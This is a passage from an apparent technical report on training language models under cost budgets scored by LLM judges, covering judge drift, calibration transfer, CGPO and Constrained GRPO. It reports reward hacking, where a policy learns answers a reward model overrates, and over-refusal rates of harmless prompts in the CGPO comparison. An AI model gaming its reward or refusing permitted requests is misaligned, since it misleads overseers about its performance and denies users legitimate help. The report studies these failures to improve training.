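The correction can still be too small. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 reference proposals, but by 0.73 on 220 others. A developer who measured the shift only on the reference proposals would have left a substantial part of it uncorrected on the others.

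When a result changes along with the judge, you can't identify the cause from accuracy alone. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity." They found a clear gain in accuracy on two of four datasets when moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, but no clear gain between successive MiniMax releases. Most of their tests asked judges to choose between two answers, so they measure how well judges rank answers but not whether their scores are too high or too low.

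### When the average cost rises during training

The same ambiguity affects the multiplier update. A change in the measured average cost has two parts:

$$\Delta \hat{J}_C = \Delta J_C + \Delta m$$

Here ΔJ_C is the change in the policy's true average cost and Δm is the change in the judge's mean bias, leaving aside random error. The multiplier responds to their sum. A shift towards harsher judging raises the multiplier and pushes an unchanged policy towards unnecessary caution. If the judge becomes more lenient, the multiplier falls and the policy may become more harmful while its measured cost stays within the budget.

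Re-scoring saved outputs can separate the judge's effect on the measured cost from the policy's. Suppose the measured cost rises from 0.40 to 0.47 after a judge update, and the average cost of a fixed reference set rises by 0.05. The developer can attribute 0.05 of the increase to the judge and 0.02 to the policy. This assumes the judge's shift is the same on both sets of outputs, which was not true of the GPT pair. It is safer to have both versions of the judge score a sample of the policy's latest outputs.

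*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a judge used as a training signal, and repeats its validation tests after each version update. Developers can avoid many of these shifts by running a judge whose weights they control and keeping its prompt fixed. If the judge has to change during training, they can hold the multiplier constant until they measure the new judge's level.

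## Causal Judge Evaluation: does a calibration hold in a new context?

Sunkavalli corrected the judges' severity on essays from the same collections that had supplied the human scores. Developers often want to use a correction more widely. They fit a calibration map on one model's answers to some prompts, and then apply it to other prompts and models. The map is a function that turns raw judge scores into expected trusted scores.

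### One score with two meanings

Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 10, and people rate the answers that it gave a 7. People rate the answers about medicines 8 on average, because the judge overlooks dangerous doses. They rate the crime fiction 4 on average, because the judge reacts to violent words. A developer who fits a single calibration to equal numbers of both will convert every 7 to a 6.

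Mapping a 7 to a 6 is right on average for the equal mix. If questions about medicines rise to 80% of the prompts and every answer still gets a 7, the average human rating rises to 7.2 while the mapped average stays at 6. This can happen even if the judge ranks the answers perfectly within each domain.

For the mapped average to be right in a new context, this condition must hold there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(S)\,] = 0$$

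S is the raw score, f is the map, and Y is the trusted score. The condition holds if the average trusted score for each raw score is the same in both contexts, or if errors in opposite directions cancel.

Errors that cancel out in the average are still dangerous in training. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes a judge that gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one domain, both probabilities are accurate. In the other, the outcome occurs in 75% of the answers scored 0.25 and 25% of those scored 0.75. The average score and the true rate are both 0.5 in each domain. If these were probabilities of harm, the multiplier would start from a correct average in the second domain, but training would steer the policy towards the answers scored 0.25, which are the more harmful ones.

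### A cheap judge and an expensive reference

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a procedure for fitting such a map and testing whether it transfers. Five policies each answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a prompt about improving the user's life, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and Llama 3.3 with instructions to confuse and mislead users.

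GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the trusted scores. Both received the same prompt and rated quality from 0 to 100, and Landesberg and Narayan rescaled the scores to 0 to 1. Because the trusted scores also come from a language model, the main experiment measures how well one model's scores predict another's. If both models overrate long answers, the calibration does not correct that error.

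The map comes from isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose four labelled answers have judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and reference scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle two reference scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving fitted values of 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9. The fitted values and the reference scores have the same mean, 0.675. A second version first combines the judge's score with the answer's length, since judges often favour long answers.

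| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error in a policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic map | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Isotonic map with answer length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

These figures are averages over runs with 500 to about 5,000 prompts and reference labels on 5% to 100% of them. The errors exclude the misleading policy. The simple map hardly changed the ranking but removed nearly three quarters of the error in level. Adding length improved the ranking but slightly increased the error in level, so a developer enforcing a budget might prefer the simpler map.

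The version with length ranked 99% of pairs correctly when it used all the prompts and had labels on only 5% of them, about 250 answers. Scoring all five policies this way cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything, but the $4 excludes the extra labels needed to test transfer.

### Intervals that include the map's own error

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In 50 runs, intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained GPT-5's average. These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were sampled, so scoring more answers narrows them around the wrong value.

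Confidence intervals computed from calibrated scores, with the calibration map treated as exact, still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the map itself, which would change if it were fitted on a different 50 labels. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the map, so scoring more answers with the judge model would have helped little.

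Landesberg and Narayan therefore estimate the average as:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in L}\bigl(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the mapped average over all n answers. The second is the average remaining error on the m labelled answers, L, where each prediction comes from a map fitted without that answer's group. To obtain an interval, Causal Judge Evaluation redraws the prompts at random 2,000 times and refits the map each time. These intervals contained the true value between 93% and 99% of the time.

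### The policy that broke the map

To test transfer, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on the base policy's answers and checked whether the average of Y − f(S) was zero for each of the other four policies. Three passed. For the misleading policy the average was −0.31, so the map overestimated the quality of its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If cost were defined as 1 minus quality, the map would underestimate this policy's average cost by the same amount, and the policy could appear to meet a cost limit that it exceeds.

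The policies differed only in their answers to the same prompts, so the calibration can still fail when a developer keeps the prompts fixed. Constrained training also changes the answers each time it updates the policy.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 labels has a margin of about ±0.055, more than half of a budget of 0.10. This margin is more useful to a developer than the pass-or-fail result, because it gives the largest error the test could have missed. The test also checks only the overall average, so a map that is too harsh on one topic and too lenient on another can pass.

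A second experiment replaced GPT-5 with an objective reference, whether code passed its unit tests. GPT-4o-mini predicted the probability of passing, and Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on GPT-4o's code, which passed 87.4% of the time. The map transferred to two other GPT-4o policies, whose pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%. These were easy cases, since assuming 87.4% for both, without using the judge, would have been off by at most 0.2 percentage points.

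The map failed for GPT-4o-mini's own code, which passed 80.9% of the time. It overestimated the rate by 6.5 points, exactly the difference between the two models' pass rates, so the mapped scores did not reflect the drop in quality at all. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model judging its own work. But they also report that pass-or-fail verdicts derived from a judge's scores barely separated correct from incorrect code. A map fitted to such a judge returns roughly the base policy's average for any policy, whether or not the judge wrote the code.

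### Transfer between kinds of task

Afrin and Shihab tested transfer on a larger scale, with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, coding, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. The main comparison covers 448 transfers, each applying a map fitted on one domain to another. "Harmful" in the table means the mapped probabilities had a larger average squared error than the raw ones.

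| Map | Share of transfers that were harmful |
|---|---|
| Shift and stretch, fitted on another domain | 34% |
| Stretch only, fitted on another domain | 13% |
| Stretch only, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | 9% |

Both maps work on the log-odds of the scores. The map with two adjustable numbers fits the old domain more closely and carries more of that domain's peculiarities to the new one. For four stronger judges, whose raw probabilities were already better, the two-number map was harmful in 55% of transfers.

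Results for single transfers are noisy, with 40 items per domain, and most judges were small models. But the advantage of a few local labels reappeared when a different model wrote the answers. Similarly, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) moved calibrations between seven benchmarks with five-point ratings and found them better than the raw judge but much worse than calibrations fitted on the target benchmark.

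Afrin and Shihab also checked whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicted a bad transfer. The difference was only weakly related to harm, and the relation almost disappeared with the second set of answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the new domain, and those labels are better used to fit a new map.

### Retail and telecom calls

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges of 242 customer-service conversations, 120 in retail and 122 in telecom. The people and the models used the same scoring rules. The table gives average scores from one human annotator and from GPT-4.1 on five of the ten metrics analysed.

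| Metric | Telecom, human | Telecom, GPT-4.1 | Retail, human | Retail, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key details captured correctly | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Confirmation in other risky cases | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

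A correction for turn efficiency would transfer fairly well, but one for irreversible actions would not. For irreversible actions in retail, multiplying GPT-4.1's average by 1.36 reproduces the human average. In telecom, the same factor only raises GPT-4.1's score from 0.20 to 0.27, while the human score is 0.99. The other two annotators also gave telecom conversations at least 0.79 on this metric, so the gap does not depend on one person.

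The judges were harsher than people on safety, although Singh and colleagues describe people as stricter. By the paper's definitions, a higher score means that the agent asked for confirmation more reliably, and the judges gave lower scores. The paper's explanation for the gap is plausible. In telecom, transferring a customer to a human is often the safe action, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task.

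They conclude that a separate linear correction for each metric is reasonable in retail but may not be enough in telecom. They base this on the correlation between human and judge averages across the ten metrics, which was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5 in telecom.

This contrast is less reliable than it looks. One metric counts the turns needed to recover from an error and averages as high as 2.5, while the human averages on the other nine never exceed 1. Without that metric, the published averages give GPT-4.1 a correlation of about 0.70 in retail and 0.43 in telecom. A correlation across metrics cannot show whether a correction works for any single metric. Testing that requires human and judge scores for individual conversations, but Singh and colleagues analysed only averages. The differences between domains in the table are stronger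 evidence against using the same correction across domains.

### Failure rates from an imperfect judge

With pass-or-fail verdicts, two numbers describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. If the real failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share p of all answers:

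$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose TPR is 0.90, FPR is 0.10 and 5% of answers are harmful. The judge flags 14% of answers, so a policy well within a 10% budget appears to exceed it. The second formula recovers the 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction and estimates TPR and FPR from human-labelled answers.

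The correction assumes that the two error rates stay constant. A calibration map assumes instead that a given score always implies the same probability of harm, but that probability depends on how common harm is. When half of all answers are harmful, 90% of the answers this judge flags are harmful, as are 10% of those it passes. A map fitted to those answers would estimate the harm rate at 21% when the true rate is 5%. Constrained training is supposed to make harm rarer, so it undermines the map's assumption even if the judge's error rates do not change.

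Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method. On pairs of answers where the first was better about half the time, maps fitted on samples where it was better 30% or 70% of the time were off by 0.14. The correction based on error rates stayed within 0.007. But when the first answer was better equally often in both sets, the map was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the correction, partly because the map used the full score and not just a verdict.

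Error rates estimated from a few labels are unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, TPR and FPR together from a small human-labelled set and a large set with judge verdicts only. It uses the labelled set to bound both error rates, which excludes values that the labels make implausible. If the labelled set contains 10 failures and the judge caught 8, the method restricts TPR to between about 0.60 and 0.88. With 80 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 0.75 and 0.84.

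In one test, Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF started from, gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The bounds reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Since this error falls roughly in proportion to the amount of data, the reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more data. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to 30%, equivalent to about 40% more data.

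Bounds that exclude the true rates bias the estimate, and Shen and colleagues prove that more data does not remove this bias when the assumed values are fixed and wrong. They use 75% intervals, which should each miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, though the intervals narrow around it with more labels. The FPR matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, a small error in the assumed FPR shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

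The method needs human labels for responses from the same model and kind of prompt as the responses the judge evaluates. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

### One budget for a mixed set of prompts

A developer who applies one map and one budget to all prompts assumes that the map's errors cancel across domains and that the mix of prompts and answers stays close to the one used for fitting. Fitting a separate map for each domain removes the first assumption but leaves fewer labels for each map. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 200 labels give a single overall correction a standard error of 0.014, but splitting them evenly across ten domains gives each domain's correction a standard error of 0.045. A separate correction is worth making if the domain's gap from the shared map is clearly larger than 0.045 and matters relative to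 the budget. If the gap is smaller than 0.045, the correction mostly adds noise.

As a middle option, a developer can keep the shared map and adjust only its level in each domain. The labelled answers should be a random sample of the policy's current outputs in that domain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that a random sample lets the correction work even if nobody knows why the judge errs. Domains without labels are still exposed to calibration errors. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates by group, warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

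Separate limits address a different problem, which exists even with a perfect judge. If 10% of prompts concern medicines and the overall limit allows 5% of answers to be harmful, half of the answers about medicines can be harmful as long as all the others are safe. A developer who would not accept that needs a separate limit for medicines, with its own multiplier. The signal for that multiplier will be noisy, because a batch of 256 answers contains only about 26 on medicines. At a true rate of 5%, the measured rate of harmful answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the developer has to average over many batches or sample these prompts more often.

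## CGPO and Constrained GRPO: pass-or-fail verdicts as costs

A developer can ask the judge only whether an output broke a stated rule, which avoids averaging grades and having to decide how much worse a 7 is than a 3. A violation has a cost of 1 and any other output has a cost of 0, so a limit of 0.05 on the average cost allows up to one output in twenty to break the rule.

### Written rules for game and robot agents

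Researchers used such costs on simulated agents before they used them on chatbots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced grid worlds and robot tasks in which every episode comes with a rule written by a crowd worker. One rule lets the agent walk on lava "only up to 5 times". The simulator charged a cost of 1 for each forbidden step or collision. A neural network learned to extract both the forbidden places and the permitted number of violations from the text, so the written rule supplied the budget as well as the cost.

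A budget of five violations is stricter in a long episode than in a short one. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) replaced the count with a rate in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, working with agents of the kind used in video games. If each step that breaks a rule costs 1, dividing the total cost by the number of steps gives the share of steps in violation, which is between 0 and 1. A designer who wants an agent to stay off lava 99% of the time can then set a budget of 0.01 without first finding out what costs are typical.

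They also showed how hard it is to get the same result with fixed penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying off lava and keeping its energy up 99% of the time each. They tried seven penalty weights per rule. With the first two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still did its task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 did.

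In these experiments, the simulator determined whether a violation had occurred. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead. GPT-3.5 condensed the written rule, and a smaller model turned the rule and a description of the agent's situation into two vectors. If the vectors were similar enough, the cost was 1. Someone still had to choose the similarity threshold for each environment (0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 for the robot).

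In one grid-world test, 89.8% of the violations this system flagged were real, and it caught 98.0% of the real ones, so its count was about 9% too high (98.0 / 89.8 ≈ 1.09). Lou and colleagues suggest that the false alarms taught their agents to avoid actions that were risky but allowed, which would explain why these agents sometimes broke the rules less often than agents trained with the true costs. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model was less accurate: 87.4% of the violations it flagged were real, and it caught 86.6% of the real ones. But its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled, so its count was only 1% too low. It would therefore have measured the violation rate more accurately, even though it would have given the agent worse guidance about which actions to avoid.

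### CGPO: every answer must pass every judge

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) used pass-or-fail verdicts to train a large chat model, Llama 3.0 70B. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. In one of their examples, the reward model gave 4.75 to a wrong solution of a fraction problem and 4.59 to the correct one.

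CGPO adds judges to cover such weaknesses, and each kind of prompt has its own selection. Half of the main judges are ordinary programs.

| What the judge checks | How it decides | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Compares the final answer with the known one | Program |
| Code | Runs the code on a series of tests | Program |
| Exact instructions | Checks requirements such as the number of paragraphs | Program |
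| Needless refusals | Llama 3.0 8B, fine-tuned to recognize refusals | Language model |
| Facts | Llama 3.0 70B compares the answer with a verified one | Language model |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2 applies a written list of unsafe categories | Language model |

The language-model judges return only pass or fail. For safety, the program compares the judge's probabilities of outputting "unsafe" and "safe" next, and fails the answer if "unsafe" is even slightly more probable.

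An answer is acceptable only if it passes all the judges assigned to its prompt. With Σ for the set of acceptable pairs of prompt s and answer a, the constraint is:

$$\Pr\bigl((s,a)\in\Sigma\bigr) \ge 1$$

The budget for violations is therefore zero. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit every answer this way in Safe RLHF, but settled for limiting an average. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning a Lagrange multiplier, so they left it out of CGPO and tried three other ways of handling violations.

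One version of CGPO gives a violating answer a reward of 0, whatever its reward-model score. An acceptable answer's reward is the estimated probability that it is better than a reference answer to the same prompt. If a violating answer would have received 0.8 and an acceptable one receives 0.3, the violating answer's reward drops to 0 and training favours the acceptable one. A second version discards the violating answers and trains on the best of the rest. A third pairs the best acceptable answer with the worst violating one and trains the policy to make the acceptable one more likely relative to the other.

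Xu and colleagues prove that if violating answers get zero reward, violations as the judges define them disappear as training continues. The proof assumes, among other things, that an optimal policy without violations exists. In practice, the penalty is also limited to the reward a violating answer would have earned, and it doesn't grow if violations persist.

CGPO was compared with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for chat models at the time. The PPO runs used one combined reward model and no judges. All runs started from the same partly trained model.

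| Result | Start | PPO | Zero reward | Filtering | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks solved | 51% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| The same, with four examples in the prompt | 57% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics solved | 44% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

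Current models solve far more of these problems, but comparing the columns is still useful. Under PPO, the share of programming tasks solved without examples in the prompt fell almost to zero, while the share solved with four examples was 62%. The model could therefore still program, but had probably stopped presenting its code in a form the tests could run. When Xu and colleagues removed all the judges from the zero-reward version, its coding scores also fell sharply after about 180 of 600 training steps.

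That run is better evidence for the judges than the comparison with PPO, where the reward model also differed. But its reported results cover only coding and mathematics, where the judges are programs, so they don't show what the language-model judges contributed.

The safety results are less favourable. The zero-reward version gave more unsafe answers than the model it started from, despite a safety judge and a formal budget of zero. It also refused the fewest harmless prompts, while the pairing version was the safest and refused the most. With the same judges, the balance between safety and helpfulness thus varied widely with the optimizer. A developer could not have set a target rate of unsafe answers, such as 2%.

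### How standardizing can distort a multiplier

Constrained GRPO, by Girgis and colleagues, gives every rule a target violation rate and its own multiplier. Its costs are mostly programmed checks. A simulator detects when a car has left the road, or a program compares an answer with the known solution. So the experiments show how the optimizer behaves when the verdicts are right, but they don't test a language model's judgment.

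The main warning in Constrained GRPO concerns the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group of answers. A developer can add the weighted reward and cost of each answer and then standardize the total, or standardize reward and cost separately and then add them. The two procedures look alike but weight the cost differently.

Take one rule. Let R_i and C_i be the reward and cost of answer i, λ the multiplier and w the weight on the reward. Girgis and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, so w is 1 − λ. Adding first gives a total of S_i = wR_i − λC_i. GRPO turns it into an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training favours the answer:

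$$A_i = \frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{w\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i} \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{C,i}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation within the group, and each Z is a standardized reward or cost. The weight on the standardized cost is λσ_C/σ_S, which can be very different from λ.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and w is 0.8, and the rewards in a group of 16 answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to the costs. If half the answers break the rule, σ_C is 0.5, and the actual weights are 0.62 on the reward and 0.78 on the cost. The cost has more influence than the reward, although its multiplier is a quarter as large. If only one answer breaks the rule, σ_C falls to 0.24 and the weights become 0.86 and 0.52, which gives the reward more influence with the same λ.

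Raising λ also changes σ_S. Because σ_S divides every part of the total, this change doesn't affect the proportions between the parts within a group. But it does change how much that group counts relative to others, which shifts the balance between the parts across the batch.

The multiplier can even vanish. In the set-up that Han analyses, the reward on a harmful prompt is already 1 minus the probability of harm, p_i, and the constraint subtracts another λp_i:

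$$r_i = 1 - p_i - \lambda p_i = 1-(1+\lambda)\,p_i$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the 1, and the standard deviation contains the same factor as the differences:

$$r_i-\bar r = -(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p), \qquad \sigma_r = (1+\lambda)\,\sigma_p$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} = -\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\sigma_p}$$

The multiplier λ cancels out of the advantages. Four answers with harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 get advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, whether λ is 0 or 4. λ can therefore keep rising because the policy is over budget without changing training on these prompts. It cancels in the same way when the costs are 0 and 1.

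### Standardizing each part first

Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and the cost separately and apply the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = w\,Z_{R,i} - \lambda\,Z_{C,i}$$

The weight on the standardized cost is now exactly λ. In Han's example, the standardized reward is the standardized cost with its sign reversed, so with w fixed at 1 the advantage is −(1 + λ) times the standardized cost, and λ affects it again. If the weights summed to 1, λ would still cancel, because w + λ is always 1. A developer whose reward already includes the cost therefore needs a multiplier that can grow independently of w, or must skip dividing by the standard deviation. Han's comparison of four normalizations under a judge-based budget favoured these two remedies.

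The repair also changes what the policy optimizes. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, which penalizes every violation by λ. If one of 16 answers is a violation, its cost is 0.94 above the group's average, and standardizing raises this to 3.9. If eight of the 16 are violations, each is 0.50 above the average, and standardizing raises this to 1.0. Training therefore penalizes each violation more on prompts where violations are rare. It also treats a prompt whose rewards differ by hundredths like one whose rewards differ widely.

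The multiplier update still uses the plain violation rate, so if the multiplier settles between its limits, the measured rate equals the budget. But training may not find the policy with the highest average reward among those with that rate.

### Lava, roads and word problems

In the first test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and the agent has to stop now and then to recharge its battery. The target rate was 1% both for stepping on lava and for letting the battery run low. When the program added reward and cost before standardizing them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. This met both limits, but the agent gave up more of its task than they required. When the program standardized reward and cost separately, the agent used the violations it was allowed and learned more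 consistently across five runs.

In the driving test, the same distortion made a constraint too weak. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path in recorded traffic scenes. It had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. The overall score in the table also covers progress and comfort.

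| Training | No at-fault collision | On the drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, reward 0 after any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| Constrained GRPO, added first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| Constrained PPO | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |

In the run that added before standardizing, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target during training. The car's progress along the route kept improving even though its nominal weight was by then almost zero. Separate standardization did better but still missed all three targets on these test scenes, narrowly in the case of driving in the right direction (98.9%). In a harder set of synthetic scenes, where the car starts from a bad position, the separately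 standardized run's compliance fell to 85.3% for collisions and 83.0% for the drivable area, and constrained PPO had the higher overall score, 0.536 to 0.516.

Giving a reward of 0 for any violation, much as CGPO does, left the model worse overall than before training. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because when every attempt in a group breaks some rule, all the rewards are 0 and don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

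The mathematics test used grade-school word problems and rewarded short answers. The constraints required correct solutions, a set format and whole-number results. Girgis and colleagues set a lower correctness target for smaller models, because a target the model cannot reach may stall its progress on the other constraints.

| Model size | Target for correct answers | Added first | Standardized first | Constrained PPO |
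|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

With the largest model, adding the scores before standardizing them produced answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 257 when each score was standardized separately, so it traded correctness for brevity. The trained models met the targets on the training problems, but on new problems even the better version fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points. A model can therefore exceed its cost budget on new prompts even when the judge makes no errors.

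### What a violation rate leaves out

People can check a violation rate more easily than an average grade. They can read 400 outputs, count how many broke the rule, and compare that count with the judge's. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error of their estimate is about 1 percentage point. The endpoints of a rating scale also don't matter, because pass-or-fail verdicts don't use one.

There is still a cut-off, but it is now in the judge's prompt. A judge told to fail answers that "could injure someone" will flag more answers than one told to fail those that "would probably injure someone", so a budget of 5% is stricter with the first wording. Xie and Alanwar found that even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change some verdicts, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out in a rate.

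Pass-or-fail verdicts also discard the degree of harm. A rude remark and a lethal dose both have a cost of 1, so a policy can stay within its cost limit by replacing several mild violations with one very serious one. A probability can preserve some of these differences, and in *Jev-as-a-Reward* a binary reward performed worse than a probability.

A developer could also write separate rules for mild and serious harm, with budgets of, say, 5% and 0.1%. The smaller budget is difficult to enforce because, at a rate of 0.1%, only about one in four batches of 256 answers contains a serious violation.

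Wrong verdicts still bias the rate, and with a low target, false alarms alone can exceed the budget. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, even a policy that never breaks the rule cannot meet a 1% budget. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions over long conversations, gives some reason to expect false alarms. It tested four candidate judges on answers written either to satisfy or to violate a constraint, and all four were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance.

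A program is usually the safer judge of an exact rule. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends checking such rules by program and giving no credit from a language-model judge when the program's check fails. Programs can also be wrong. For example, CGPO's mathematics judge rejects a correct solution if the final answer is in the wrong format, which Xu and colleagues accept because it also teaches the policy to follow the format. But a fixed program's verdict on a given answer doesn't change over time, so its false alarms don't add scale drift to the measured rate.

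## Safety as a Budget: what a biased judge does to the constraint

A language-model judge can be too harsh or too lenient on average, for instance because its prompt contains an earlier score or because its provider has replaced the model. The studies that measured these errors did not train a policy under a budget, so the effect on training had only been inferred. Han tested it by training policies under a budget and changing the level of the judge's scores while keeping their order.

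### Two budgets for a small model

The policy is Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that reads images and text. Some harmful requests in the experiment look innocent without the image, because the text asks for the steps of "this activity" and the image shows what the activity is. The policy should learn to refuse such requests but still answer harmless ones that look risky.

A scorer reads the request and the answer, but not the image. For harmful prompts it gives p_h, the probability that the answer really helps with the request. For harmless prompts it gives p_r, the probability that the answer refuses or evades, and p_f, the probability that the answer is useful. The base reward is 1 − p_h on harmful prompts and 0.65p_f + 0.35(1 − p_r) on harmless ones. The average p_h on harmful prompts and the average p_r on harmless prompts each have a budget of 0.10. Each budget has its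 own multiplier, which moves at every step by half the gap between a moving average of the scores and the budget, and stays between 0 and 10.

Han had the untrained policy answer 598 harmful prompts four times each and kept for training only those that drew both harmful and harmless answers, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal scores. Training used 120 of these prompts and 200 harmless ones, and lasted 80 steps with 32 answers each.

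Han compared two scorers. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is a commercial "decision model" that returns numbers and no text. As Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, a developer can ask it yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, or request a score along a range of described levels. The other scorer is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that Han used without further training. The method comes from *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). The prompt lists the possible answers by number and ends just before the model would write its choice. A program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer's number coming next. This report calls the second scorer the open readout.

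A third model, Qwen3.8-Max, evaluated the trained policies by labelling each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. It never supplied a reward. The test set has 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless ones, and the untrained policy gave harmful answers to 17.1% of the adversarial prompts.

### The budget minus the bias

Let h be the true share of harmful answers and ĥ the scorer's average on the same answers. The mean bias b is the difference between them, so ĥ = h + b. With a budget of ε, the multiplier can come to rest in only three ways:

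| Multiplier at rest | Scorer's average | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between zero and the cap | ĥ = ε | h = ε − b |
| At zero | ĥ ≤ ε | h ≤ ε − b |
| At the cap | ĥ ≥ ε | h ≥ ε − b |

The middle column follows from the update rule. A multiplier between zero and its cap stops changing only if the scorer's average equals the budget. A multiplier at zero stays there only if the update would not raise it, and one at the cap stays there only if the update would not lower it. Replacing ĥ with h + b gives the last column.

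If the scorer overestimates the rate of harmful answers by b, the constraint limits the true rate to ε − b. With a harm budget ε of 0.10, overestimating by 0.04 lowers the limit to 6%, and underestimating by 0.05 raises it to 15%. If the scorer underestimates by 0.15 and 20% of the policy's answers are harmful at the start, the measured rate is 5%, so the constraint is already met and the multiplier falls to zero.

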